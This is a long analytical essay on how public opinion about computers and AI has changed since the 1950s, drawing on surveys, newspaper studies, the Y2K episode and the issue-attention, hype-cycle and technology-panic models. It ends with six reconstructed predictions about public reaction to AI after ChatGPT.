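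Attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. By 2010 books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak. But this winter was also uneven. Universities went on teaching AI, some companies kept their rule-based programs and called them "business logic", and in South Korea funding and publications rose. Relational databases also began as a bold idea whose practicality was disputed, and start-ups brought them to market at about the same time, but they never had a comparable bust. Big promises alone therefore don't predict a collapse. It also mattered whether ordinary customers could use the product without a staff of specialists.

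### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) provides the longest record of whether people outside the industry also lost faith. Fast and Horvitz collected more than three million *New York Times* articles published between January 1986 and mid-2016 and picked out every paragraph containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", more than 8,000 in total. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph on five-point scales for its relevance to AI and its optimism or pessimism about AI's future, and marked which of a list of hopes and concerns it expressed.

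Fast and Horvitz dropped paragraphs with an average relevance of 3 or less and grouped the rest by article. An article counted as optimistic if its average attitude was above 3 and as pessimistic if it was below 3. They divided the number of AI articles by the total number of articles the newspaper published that year.

The newspaper's coverage of AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest level in 1995, and rose sharply from late 2009. Across the study, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Complaints that AI was making too little progress were more common in the early years than later, so the newspaper did report some disappointment, but mostly it responded by writing less about AI.

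The mix of fears also changed. The share of AI articles that mentioned humans losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. This trend rests on only 231 mentions in thirty years, and the method probably inflates that number. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if just one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs marked for military uses of AI, about a fifth did not express the concern. Requiring two workers to mark a paragraph would have removed these errors but missed 41% of the real cases.

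The study has other limits as evidence of public reactions. It covers one newspaper with an unusually educated readership, and it starts at the height of the boom, so it can't show how coverage rose. Dictation programs and machines that read the numbers on cheques reached customers in the 1990s, but their makers usually avoided the term AI, so the study's search terms would have missed articles about them. Part of the fall in coverage may therefore reflect a change of label. To the extent that the fall was real, it looks more like complacency than backlash, since coverage fell while the techniques were improving and spreading.

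None of these histories cites a poll that asked people about AI. The nearest evidence comes from surveys about computers. Most Californians in 1974, and most Americans in the Harris survey reported in January 1980, thought computers had improved life. Those surveys fall at the beginning and end of the supposed first winter. They don't rule out disappointment with AI, but there is no direct evidence of it. The groups known to have lost faith were those who had paid, like the businesses that bought computers in the 1950s.

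### Controversy as a source of attention

Simone Natale and Andrea Ballatore suggest why belief in thinking machines might survive such failures. For *Imagining the thinking machine*, they closely read about 100 articles from each of *Scientific American* and *New Scientist*, and found that writers often described machines in words for human faculties. A 1971 headline announced that a Japanese robot had "real feeling", but the robot only had a sense of touch. Writers also tended to treat current failures as things machines would later achieve. A few of these forecasts were sound, such as one from 1964 that a single computer would control traffic in busy parts of cities within twenty years.

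Critics appeared in the same magazines from the beginning. In 1951 the physicist Louis Ridenour calculated that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it and the power of Niagara to run it. Natale and Ballatore argue that such attacks helped keep the idea alive, because a dispute between believers and sceptics attracts attention that neither side would get alone. They compare this to parapsychology, where arguments over whether the phenomena exist keep the subject going. They think the story of hype followed by disillusionment fits research funding well, but not the idea of the thinking machine, which people disputed even in the most optimistic years.

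They show convincingly that criticism was there early. Showing that criticism prolonged belief is harder, because it would require comparing AI with a similar idea that nobody attacked. The magazines they studied also had mainly expert readers. If they are right, loud criticism of AI is a poor sign that enthusiasm is about to end, and critics may keep people talking about machine minds even after investors have left.

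### Whose enthusiasm might collapse

The dispute over the first winter affects the estimated chance of another. Under the standard account, enthusiasm collapsed in both cycles, and the formula introduced earlier gives a 75% chance that it will collapse next time. If Haigh is right, it collapsed only once. Leaving out the 1970s gives one collapse in one cycle and an estimate of 67%, with a one-in-twenty chance that the true rate is below 22%. Counting the 1970s as a cycle that enthusiasm survived gives one collapse in two cycles and an estimate of 50%.

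These figures apply to funders, investors and researchers. There are no measured cases for the general public, so almost no evidence supports a forecast that the public will become disillusioned with AI because it did so in 1974 or 1987.

The conditions behind the bust of 1987 have also partly changed. Haigh writes that AI in the twentieth century was mostly academic, depended on governments and was rarely applied outside the laboratory, while today investors fund it and large technology companies build it into products people already use. When a few officials paid for most of the research, one decision could stop it. Users who find a product helpful have no reason to give it up because a government programme has failed.

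Haigh expects investors to be disappointed even if the technology succeeds, as they were with American railways in the nineteenth century and internet companies after 2000. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. It has since dropped out of the top 50, although its sales and profits are higher. AI share prices could therefore fall without any drop in use or change in whether people like AI.

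## Microchips, home computers and robots, 1978–2021

By 1978 a microprocessor, a computer processor on a single silicon chip, cost less than £5 and could do the work of a giant computer from a few years earlier. That March, BBC producer Edward Goldwyn's film *Now the Chips are Down* (1978) showed British viewers a driverless tractor, an automated car production line and a machine that read books aloud to a blind man. In its billing for the film, the BBC predicted that the chip would eliminate "millions of jobs" and asked why nobody was talking about it.

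The film ended with a black screen and a complaint that the government was "totally unaware" of what was coming. The museum curator Tilly Blyth writes that these words shocked the nation. James Callaghan, the prime minister, later said the film had helped alert people, though by one account he had ordered a study of microcomputers some months before it. Most of the evidence of alarm comes from broadcasters, politicians and trade unions, so it is hard to tell how far the wider public shared it.

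In June 1978 Callaghan gave the Central Policy Review Staff, the Cabinet's think tank, a role in studying microelectronics, according to a minister's statement in Hansard (1978), Parliament's official record. In the Commons that November, a Labour MP complained of "fantastic romancing" about microprocessors and jobs, but agreed that the effect could be serious. The employment minister, Harold Walker, replied that a new group was studying the next five to ten years. When another MP then asked how many jobs might be lost, Walker refused to guess, Hansard (1978) records.

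Despite warnings that chips would destroy jobs, Callaghan announced a £55 million project on 6 December to get British industry to use microprocessors. Hansard (1979) records that £10 million of this was for publicity and training. According to the Department of Employment (1979), the industry secretary, Eric Varley, argued that losing markets to foreign competitors put far more jobs at risk than microelectronics did. The opposition largely agreed. A Conservative pamphlet reprinted in Computer Weekly's *Cashing in on the Chips* (1979) called the threat to jobs a "non-problem" compared with Britain's failure to learn new skills. The main objection came from the left. The Marxist writer Chris Harman complained that Labour had committed more than £400 million to the technology without taking any step to protect jobs.

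Some predictions were extreme. In 1980 a new book forecast that Britain would need only 10% of its labour force by 2000, according to a newspaper report headed *Economists call on U.K. Govt to modify policies*. More people were working in Britain in 2000 than in 1980, but for a few years the pessimists seemed to be right, because unemployment passed three million in 1982.

Researchers at the Policy Studies Institute tested the link between microchips and unemployment by surveying 1,200 manufacturing workplaces. They attributed only 5% of the manufacturing jobs lost since 1981 to new technology, or 15,000 to 20,000 a year, according to *Technology accepted by British, says survey*, a 1985 newspaper report. Of the 776 workplaces that had introduced the technology, 7% named opposition from workers or unions as a main obstacle, while 45% mentioned a shortage of qualified staff. Fleet Street's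 newspaper printers, who fiercely resisted computers, were a well-publicised exception. Such a survey misses factories that closed because a competitor automated first, so 5% is probably too low. But the true share would have to be several times higher for the chip to be the main cause of the unemployment.

The alarm also led the BBC to start teaching people about computers. According to Blyth's *The legacy of BBC Micro*, the BBC's education department sent two producers around the world to study microelectronics and, in August 1980, sent their report to every MP. The BBC then broadcast a series of programmes, backed by courses and books, and commissioned its own home computer, which hundreds of thousands of people bought. The project editor, David Allen, recalled that the aim was for people to control computing instead of being controlled by it. Blyth asks whether Britons would have taken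 up computers anyway, since cheap machines were already on sale. Her online questionnaire, which 292 people with an interest in 1980s computing completed, could not settle this.

### Fear of computers in the early 1980s

Robert Lee's 1963 survey found Americans mostly enthusiastic about computers, with an undercurrent of unease. Twenty years later P. R. Morrison published an Australian survey based on Lee's, and the results looked much gloomier. According to Noble and O'Connor's *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage*, the belief that computers are beneficial tools explained most of the variation in answers to Lee's survey, while a group of fears explained most of it in Morrison's. These were fears that computers would put people out of work, dehumanise them, make mistakes and have power over their lives.

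This does not show that people had turned against computers. Both researchers used factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer alike and calculates how much of the variation in answers each group accounts for. The largest factor shows where people differ most, not what most of them think. If all of Morrison's respondents had been equally afraid of losing work to computers, that fear would have explained none of the variation. The result also depends on how many questions a researcher asks about each subject. Morrison, unlike Lee, surveyed only students at one university.

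Grant Noble and Steve O'Connor did a similar survey at the same university in April 1984, using the terminals of the library's new computer catalogue. Distrust of computers was again the largest factor among the 271 people who gave usable answers. But on average they tended to disagree that there is no limit to what computers can do, and they disagreed more strongly with the idea that computers have minds of their own. 95.6% found the catalogue acceptable, though the most distrustful third were slightly less likely to expect to use it again. The survey left out anyone who distrusted computers enough to stay away from the terminals.

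An American study from the same period suggests that people's opinions of computers depended on what the computers were used for. Wagman (1983), in *A factor analytic study of the psychological implications of the computer*, asked 121 students at the University of Illinois about computers in ten areas of life. Scores could run from 10, the most favourable, to 70, with 40 as neutral. Criminal justice scored 33 and mathematics 34, but medicine scored 46, education 47 and counselling 52. The students were happy for computers to keep records on criminals but did not want to discuss their own problems with one, so they may have been least willing to accept the uses that would affect them most personally.

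*Social Correlates of Public Attitudes Toward New Communication Technologies* (Reese, Shoemaker and Danielson, 1987) reports interviews with 1,076 Texans in early 1984, when 14% of households in the state had a computer. Of those interviewed, 69% thought everyone needed to know about computers, and 52% expected the government to use new communication technology to invade people's privacy. Older respondents gave more pessimistic answers to all five of the survey's questions about technology. But age was a weak predictor of people's answers, since age, education and income together explained at most 11% of the variation on any question, and only 1% on privacy.

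### Whether familiarity reduced fear

The spread of home computers tested Ulric Neisser's prediction that the public's unease about computers would pass. Census Bureau surveys found a computer in 8% of American households in 1984 and 62% in 2003, when 55% had internet access.

Between 1983 and 2003 the US National Science Foundation asked Americans eight times whether they agreed that "computers and factory automation will create more jobs than they will eliminate". The Center for the Governance of AI (2019), a research group then at Oxford, asked 2,000 Americans an updated version of the question in 2018. About as many people disagreed as in the earlier surveys. The share who agreed was 12 percentage points lower than in 2003, and the share who answered "don't know" was 18 points higher.

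The center acknowledges that the comparison has weaknesses. It replaced "computers and factory automation" with "automation and AI" in the question and surveyed people online instead of by telephone, which may produce more "don't know" answers. Nobody asked the question between 2003 and 2018, so the data would miss a rise and fall in those years. But nothing in the figures suggests that people became more hopeful about jobs as they got used to computers.

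A question about AI itself gives a similar result. In 1987 the polling firm Cambridge Reports asked Americans what would happen to society if scientists really could build computers with artificial intelligence. The Monmouth University Polling Institute repeated the question in 2015 with a probability sample of 1,005 adults:

| Expected effect of AI on society | 1987 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| More harm than good | 39% | 42% |
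| Equal amounts of both | 29% | 43% |
| More good than harm | 20% | 11% |

If the 1987 sample was about as large, the rise in "more harm than good" could be due to chance, but the fall in "more good than harm" almost certainly isn't. Optimism about AI declined in the years when most Americans got a computer, internet access and a mobile phone.

Yet within the 2015 poll, people who relied more on technology were less afraid of AI. Among those who relied on technology a great deal in daily life, 36% worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race, compared with 56% of those who didn't rely on it at all. Lee found much the same pattern in 1963. Users are calmer in every survey, but the public as a whole doesn't become calmer as use grows.

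Part of the answer is that even a huge increase in the use of technology may reduce worry only modestly. Suppose that in the early 1980s 5% of people relied on technology a great deal, 15% somewhat, 30% not much and 50% not at all (these shares are invented). If each group had worried as much as the same group did in 2015, 52% of the public would have been worried, only 8 points more than the actual 44% in 2015. That difference probably overstates the effect of using technology, because education matters too. Only 28% of college graduates were worried, compared with 54% of people with no more than a high school education, and graduates were about twice as likely to rely heavily on technology.

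The other part is that what people were judging kept changing. Someone asked about AI in 1987 or 2015 had to imagine a machine more advanced than the one on their desk. People seem to have grown comfortable with the computers they had but stayed wary of the next kind. In the Monmouth poll, 61% owned a device with voice recognition, but 67% thought self-driving delivery trucks were a bad idea and 65% objected to robotic nurses. Familiarity with today's chatbots may likewise do little to reassure people about more capable AI.

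It is harder to say whether individuals changed their minds or younger people replaced older ones. Replacement alone should have made the public more hopeful. The young adults of 1987 were between 46 and 62 in 2015, so if they had kept the optimism that younger Texans showed in 1984, middle-aged people in 2015 should have been fairly positive about AI. Instead, about 45% of people aged 35 to 54 and 47% of those over 55 expected it to do more harm than good, compared with 33% of those under 35. People may grow warier with age, or the Texans' answers about cable television and home computers may have been a poor guide to their views on AI. Only a survey that reinterviewed the same people over decades could distinguish these explanations.

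In February 1993 *Time* and CNN asked 1,000 Americans whether computers had made their lives better, but the chart of answers is missing from the online version of Christopher John Farley's item. A later survey suggests that people can answer differently when they judge their own experience. In 2017 Northeastern University and Gallup found that 79% of Americans thought AI had so far had a positive effect on their lives, though most of the same people expected it to destroy more jobs than it created.

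### The year-2000 problem

In the late 1990s experts warned the public that many computers might fail when the year 2000 began. To save memory, many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they might treat 2000 as 1900. To find the age of someone born in 1935, such a program would subtract 35 from 99 in 1999 and get 64, but a year later it would subtract 35 from 0 and get minus 35. Engineers feared that similar errors would stop payments, power stations and aircraft.

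Governments and companies spent several years checking and rewriting software. Estimates of the worldwide cost start at about $300 billion, roughly a third of it spent in the United States. Gallup found that the share of Americans expecting major problems fell from about a third in late 1998 to less than a tenth in December 1999. The risk was also shrinking as engineers finished their repairs, so this decline in concern was not complacency as defined here.

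Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. A ground station that processed pictures from American spy satellites failed for a time, and a hospital laboratory in Sheffield sent more than 150 pregnant women the wrong results for a Down's syndrome test. Many commentators concluded that the warning had been a hoax.

A quiet New Year was weak evidence for that conclusion, because successful repairs could also explain it. Suppose someone thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance that unrepaired systems would have failed badly. If repairs work nine times out of ten, a quiet night should lower that estimate only to 47% (0.45 ÷ 0.95). Someone who forgot about the repairs, and assumed that a real problem had only a 10% chance of passing quietly, would lower it to 9% (0.05 ÷ 0.55) and so be much more likely to think the warning had been false.

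Critics had a better argument that countries such as Italy and South Korea had spent much less and also had few problems. This suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries bought much of their software from companies that had already fixed it for American customers, and because they started late, they could copy repairs that others had paid to develop. The warning was probably right about many individual systems but wrong about how badly society would suffer if some failed.

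It is unclear whether the episode made people doubt later warnings. Showing this would require a survey that asked the same people about another computer risk before and after January 2000. The polls on jobs and AI show no lasting loss of concern, since Americans were at least as pessimistic in 2015 and 2018 as before 2000.

### Watson and the fear of robots

In February 2011 Watson, a computer built by IBM, beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. Soon afterwards 22% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they had heard a lot about it, and 35% a little. Marist Poll cites this as a sign that awareness of AI was growing rapidly, but a single poll can't show a change over time.

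In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation. They first judged, with a group of machine-learning researchers, whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, based on how much each required abilities such as originality, persuasion and finger dexterity. An occupation was at "high risk" if the model gave it more than a 70% chance of being automatable. The estimate covered what computers might technically be able to do "perhaps over the next decade or two", not how many jobs employers would automate.

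Educated readers soon repeated the number without these qualifications, turning an estimate of what might become possible into a prediction of what would happen. ITIF (2017), a technology policy think tank, criticised Pew for citing the estimate without mentioning the 20-year period, and called its methodology shoddy. The foreword to the Northeastern and Gallup report said that, by some forecasts, up to half of American jobs "will disappear" within 20 years. The summary of the Heldrich Center's *What Me Worry?*, a survey by researchers on workforce policy, says the Oxford authors concluded that nearly half of current jobs will vanish. In 2016, researchers for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, looked at the tasks people do within each job and estimated that 9% of jobs were at high risk.

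Polls from these years consistently show a general-personal gap:

| Survey | For workers in general | For themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center (2016) | About two-thirds expected machines to do much of today's human work within 50 years | 11% of workers were concerned about losing their job to automation |
| Smith and Anderson (2017), in *Automation in Everyday Life* | 77% thought it realistic that machines might one day do many human jobs | 30% of workers thought machines would probably do most of their job in their lifetime |
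| Northeastern University and Gallup, published 2018 | 73% expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created | 23% of workers were worried about losing their job to new technology |

The surveys used different questions, so the figures in the right-hand column do not establish that personal fear nearly tripled and then fell. A worker can expect a machine to take over their job decades from now without worrying about it today. When the Associated Press and NORC polled people about a shorter period, most thought their own jobs were safe for at least the next decade (Rugaber, 2017).

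The gap doesn't prove that people were deluding themselves. If everyone knew that AI was about to eliminate one job in ten, they would all expect a net loss, and most would still be right to think their own job was safe. Some answers are harder to reconcile. In Pew's 2016 report, 80% of workers expected their jobs to exist in much the same form in 50 years. If machines take over more than a fifth of today's jobs by then, some of those workers must be wrong.

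As in the 1950s, experience of automation did not reassure the workers it had harmed. Aaron Smith and Monica Anderson of Pew found that 6% of Americans said they had already lost a job, pay or hours to automation. Of these workers, 57% expected machines to do most of their job within their lifetime, compared with 28% of other workers. Workers with less education were also more worried. In the Northeastern and Gallup survey, 28% of those without a bachelor's degree feared losing their job to new technology, compared with 15% of those with one.

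The surveys also confirm Lee's finding that people can be hopeful and uneasy at the same time. In May 2017 Pew found that 72% of Americans were worried about a future in which machines could do many human jobs, and 33% were enthusiastic. The figures total more than 100%, so some people were both. That autumn Gallup reported that, of the 76% of adults who expected AI to change life fundamentally, 77% were positive about its effect on work and life, or about 59% of all adults. The two surveys differed because of their questions, not because the public had changed its mind over the summer. Pew had described a world in which machines already did many people's jobs, while Gallup had asked about AI's overall effect over ten years.

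In the late 2010s, unlike in the 1960s, worry about jobs was high while unemployment was low. Unemployment averaged 4.4% in 2017 and 3.7% in 2019, yet 48% of Americans told Pew in March 2019 that automation had mostly hurt workers, and only 22% that it had helped, according to the Aspen Institute. Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to say it had hurt workers. A strong job market doesn't always end pessimism about automation, though it may keep that pessimism from becoming urgent.

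Some evidence suggests that Americans didn't see automation as an urgent issue. In the Heldrich Center's survey of 827 Americans, 43% called technology a major threat to workers, but 64% said the same about companies moving jobs abroad. Large majorities supported remedies when pollsters suggested them. In a Pew survey, 85% favoured limiting machines mainly to dangerous or unhealthy jobs if they became able to do most human work. But Andrew Yang, who built his 2020 presidential campaign around automation and a guaranteed income, won less than 3% of the vote in the New Hampshire primary and withdrew.

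The public also expected powerful AI much sooner than experts did. In the 2018 survey by the Center for the Governance of AI, the median respondent gave a 54% chance that by 2028 machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. In 2016, AI researchers had given a 50% chance that machines would meet a stricter definition by 2061. The survey respondents were predicting what machines would be able to do, rather than crediting existing machines with abilities they lacked, and 2028 has not yet arrived.

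### The turn against social media companies

While people worried about future robots, they became angry with technology companies over products they already used. In 2016 Russian operatives used Facebook and other sites to try to influence the American presidential election. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. Pew found that the share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in 2019. The Future of Life Institute, discussing a survey by the Center for the Governance of AI, noted that most Americans did not trust Facebook by the start of 2019.

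People kept using the products even as their trust fell. About 68% of American adults used Facebook in 2016 and 69% in 2019, so falling trust would have been a bad way to forecast the company's number of users. It may have been a better guide to politics. In the Northeastern and Gallup survey, 70% of respondents, including 64% of Republicans, wanted the government to do more to protect personal information by regulating companies that use AI.

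The laws that followed varied by country. In 2017 Germany passed a law allowing fines of up to €50 million for large platforms that failed to remove illegal posts. The European Union's general privacy law took effect in 2018, but legislators had adopted it before the American election, so it was not a response to the scandals. The EU proposed broader rules for platforms in December 2020 and adopted them in 2022. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 for breaking earlier promises on privacy. Congress held many hearings and in 2018 made websites liable for knowingly helping sex trafficking, but by the end of 2021 it had passed no general privacy law.

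The failure in Congress fits the suggestion that the Privacy Act of 1974 passed partly because no powerful group stood to lose much. European law offered a ready remedy this time too, but adopting it would have cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal.

California did pass a general privacy law, in June 2018, because its voters could bypass the legislature. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had collected enough signatures to put a strict privacy measure on the November ballot. He offered to withdraw it if legislators passed a similar law first. Technology companies disliked both versions, but legislators could amend an ordinary law much more easily than one passed by voters. The companies did little to stop the bill, which passed unanimously.

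## Models of public reaction and what they predicted for AI

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, forecasters had three general models of how people react to a new problem or technology, as well as the record of public reactions to computers since 1946. The models were Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle (1972), Gartner's hype cycle (1995) and Amy Orben's cycle of technology panics (2020). Downs wrote about the public's attention to social problems, Gartner about what businesses expect from a technology, and Orben mainly about fears of what new media do to children. All three models predict that strong reactions pass, but their predictions differ on whether people become more or less worried as they start using the technology.

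### Downs and the fading of attention

Downs, an economist, used the environment as his example but meant to describe American domestic problems more generally. At first only experts know about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are also confident that the country can fix the problem quickly. Next they learn how much money a solution would take and how much the groups that benefit from the way things are would have to give up. Interest then declines as people become discouraged or bored and a newer problem takes over the headlines. After that, interest in the old problem revives only now and then. Matthew Cahn of California State University, Northridge, quotes Downs's description of this last stage as "a twilight realm of lesser attention".

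Downs expected only some problems to fade like this. Simonpoli (2023), writing for a London School of Economics blog, lists the three features that make a problem likely to fade. Most people don't suffer from it themselves, a majority or a powerful minority gains from the arrangements that cause it, and it isn't dramatic enough to hold people's interest. A forecaster in 2022 could have made a reasonable guess about whether AI had the first two features, but the third depended on what AI companies would release next.

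Downs relied on his impressions of public opinion, not on measurements. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his model by counting the 2,071 times the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. This is limited support for the model, because the busiest of five decades must contain at least 20% of an area's events, and the peak decade for natural resources contained only 29%. The peak decade for the environment, Downs's own example, contained 67%.

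Peters and Hogwood's results for the years after a peak are more useful. In five policy areas, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it, so the government did not go back to ignoring the problem. Housing, which also peaked in the 1940s but is not among the five, was about as active afterwards as before. Peters and Hogwood also compared the peaks with answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. Public concern and government activity peaked in the same decade in seven of 12 areas, and in four others the government's peak came a decade later. A government may therefore still be setting up agencies after public concern has declined.

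They also warned that attention to a crisis follows a different pattern from attention to other issues. The Second World War did not drop out of the news because people got bored with it. If AI keeps producing events that affect people, Downs's model gives little reason to expect attention to fade as it does with other issues.

Public opinion on the environment itself followed the model only in part. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern*, a review of about ten years of polls by the research institute Resources for the Future, found that pollution had largely disappeared from people's answers about the country's biggest problems, but that support for protecting the environment had held up. A later article, Resources' *Public opinion on the environment*, describes large majorities in every class and social group as committed to environmental protection.

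### Gartner's curve and its tests

In 1995 Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, noticed that interest in new technologies tended to rise, fall and then rise again, according to The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'*. *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003) gives the fullest early account. A breakthrough or demonstration starts the cycle, often before anyone can buy a working product. The media speculate about the technology's prospects, start-ups multiply, and expectations peak while less than 5% of the eventual customers have adopted it. Early products then disappoint, the press turns negative, and interest falls into a "trough of disillusionment". The surviving companies improve their products, customers learn what the technology is good for, and widespread adoption begins when about 30% of the intended users have it.

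Linden and Fenn explain the regularity by human nature: "the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology". They give most technologies five to eight years to complete the cycle, but allow one or two decades for some and two to four years for others. The fastest may skip the peak and the trough. "Ghost" technologies stall, others become extinct, and "phoenix" technologies keep cycling between enthusiasm and disappointment. They listed artificial intelligence as a phoenix. With this many exceptions, almost any history of a technology is compatible with the model, so a forecaster has to test the basic curve without the exceptions.

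Gartner's analysts place technologies on the curve by consensus. Lee Rainie of the Pew Research Center said the hype cycle was "not specifically based on data", although the analysts' judgements often matched those of other well-informed observers. Researchers have tested the curve by following technologies through Gartner's successive reports, as in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010). *The hype cycle model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) searched Gartner's databases for hype cycles and found that the reports were inconsistent with the model. It suggested that researchers could study hype without using the hype cycle.

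Michael Mullany, an investor, reviewed 20 years of Gartner's charts in 2016. Icon Ventures' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles* says the predictions had held up "not that well." *The Economist* extended Mullany's work in August 2024. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* estimates that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from excitement through disappointment to widespread use, and that six in ten of those that reach the disappointment stage never recover.

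If every technology that recovers also becomes widely used, these two estimates imply that about 50 of every 100 technologies fell into the trough, with 20 recovering to complete the cycle and 30 never recovering. The other 50 took a different path, such as spreading without a crash or never catching on. The full curve therefore describes a minority of cases, and even a technology known to be in the trough would have only a 40% chance of recovering.

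People find the curve more convincing than the evidence warrants because the famous examples fit it. Railways and the internet both had a boom, a crash and a recovery. *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* points out that cloud computing and social media spread without a general bust, while home 3D printers boomed but have not recovered. Gartner's lists are also selective. According to *Worth Reading* (2020), a networking blog's summary of Mullany's review, nobody noticed some major technologies even as they were becoming mainstream. A count based on Gartner's charts misses these technologies and so exaggerates how often hype comes first.

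Other research partly supports the model. In a 2023 review, *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, Shi and Herniman conclude that most studies confirm that hype exists but do not explain why it rises and falls. One study of Dutch biofuels, for example, found signs of hype in all three technologies it followed between 2000 and 2008. Shi and Herniman also note that Gartner's vertical axis sometimes represents expectations and sometimes visibility. The difference matters for forecasting public opinion, since a technology can get more coverage because people have come to dislike it.

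It was hard to tell where AI was on the curve, even for someone who trusted the model. In 2020 Tim Cross wrote in *The Economist*, in *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*, that many people felt AI had failed to deliver after years of hype. That would mean AI was sliding into the trough two years before ChatGPT. If ChatGPT instead began a new cycle, the model predicted rising excitement for 2023. In June 2024 Gartner placed generative AI, which produces text and images, just past its peak, according to 404 Media's *Generative AI hype cycle is hitting trough of disillusionment*. The complaint then was that companies were not getting the value they had paid for, as it had been with office computers in the 1950s and expert systems in 1987.

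### Orben's cycle of panics

Orben (2020) begins *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* with radio. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Fears of radio have almost disappeared, but researchers have asked nearly the same questions about comic books, television, video games and social media.

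In the first of Orben's four stages, a technology spreads, and people blame it for some social change that already worries them, such as youth crime. Many assume that technology drives society and that nobody can steer it, and in one study 53% of policymakers agreed that it is an autonomous force that cannot be stopped. Politicians then gain credit by confronting the industry, but leave the search for solutions to scientists. The scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they start again from the simplest question, whether the new device harms children. Before they have a useful answer, a newer technology arrives and people start worrying about that instead.

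Orben and Gartner therefore disagree about the effect of use. Gartner says experience eventually replaces inflated expectations with a sensible appreciation of the product, while Orben says widespread concern begins when more of the population starts to use it. They also give different reasons for the end of a cycle. Orben argues that research never settles the worry, so the cycle ends only when people start worrying about a newer technology instead.

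The model is an interpretation of past cases, all involving technologies that caused a panic. Nobody can say how likely a panic is without also listing the technologies that spread through homes and schools unopposed. Genetically modified crops set off a bitter dispute in Europe, but Nisbet (2006) set out to explain why they had caused little controversy in the United States. This difference suggests that human nature alone is not enough to cause a panic.

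### Six predictions, made with hindsight

The following list of predictions is a reconstruction made in December 2026, and nobody published it before ChatGPT. Knowing the results could have biased the list towards predictions that succeeded and thresholds that the results would meet. Each prediction rests on a model or evidence from before November 2022, and for some of them that evidence was unfavourable. The thresholds are arbitrary, but without them almost any result could count as a success.

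| Prediction | Result between November 2022 and December 2026 that would count against it |
|---|---|
| 1. Large minorities credit machines with human-like minds, despite corrections | In most probability samples, fewer than 10% say that current AI is conscious, has feelings or thinks as people do |
| 2. People fear for others more than for themselves | In most surveys that ask about the same harm both ways, the general share is less than 10 points above the personal share |
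| 3. Approval rises with use | The share of people who use AI grows by at least 10 points, but the share with a favourable view does not grow |
| 4. Attention fades within a few years | News coverage of AI, and the share naming it as the country's most important problem, are higher in late 2026 than in 2023 |
| 5. Opposition becomes binding law only where the grievance is concrete and an institution can be held to it | A legislature responds to opposition with a binding law aimed mainly at a general or future harm, such as mass unemployment or loss of control over AI |
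| 6. Governments begin with commissions, training schemes and voluntary pledges | Several major governments impose legal restrictions on AI developers before trying any of these |

None of the three models deals with human-like minds, so the prediction about them comes almost entirely from the record. Lee still found the belief in 1963, after years of corrections, and some of ELIZA's users seemed to share it. But the best available percentage, 14% in Canada in 1971, is smaller than "large minorities" suggests. It passes only because the threshold is as low as 10%. The threshold also applies only to what people believe, not to whether they are mistaken.

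The general-personal gap has better evidence. Surveys from 2016 to 2018 found it repeatedly, and the polls of the early 1960s are consistent with it. Orben cites a related observation, that critics of a technology tend to be "interestingly immune" to the harm they see it doing to others. The exception is workers who had already lost a job, pay or hours to automation. Most of them expected machines to take over their current work too. If AI harmed many people directly, the predicted gap should therefore shrink, which would be an early sign that AI was having a larger effect than earlier computers.

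The record mostly contradicts the most common reassurance about new technology, that approval rises with use. Americans became less hopeful about AI between 1987 and 2015, as computers and the internet spread. Any single survey seems to support the reassurance because users are calmer than other people, but people who already like AI are more likely to try it. A fair test therefore has to follow the whole public over time.

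All three models predict that attention will fade, but their timetables differ. Downs set no deadline, Gartner's usual range is five to eight years, and Orben's cycle lasts until a newer technology comes along. The prediction that attention will fade "within a few years" is based on the automation scare, which was intense in early 1961 and fading by early 1965. After the AI boom of the 1980s, coverage in the *New York Times* took about eight years to reach its lowest point. Concern about privacy, which grew for four decades, may be an exception to this fading, though few polls measured its salience. If attention to AI is still growing in late 2026, the "within a few years" prediction will have failed, but Downs's model could still prove right in the 2030s.

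In the prediction about laws, a grievance is concrete if people can say what has happened or is about to happen to them, and which organisation is responsible. A law is binding if it requires or forbids something of the people who build or use the technology. The laws on credit files in 1970 and federal records in 1974 fit the prediction well. The census dispute involved a clear grievance and a clear institution but produced no law. It does not count against the prediction, which is only about where laws can arise, not whether they will. The retraining act of 1962 does not count against it either, because it required nothing of companies that automated.

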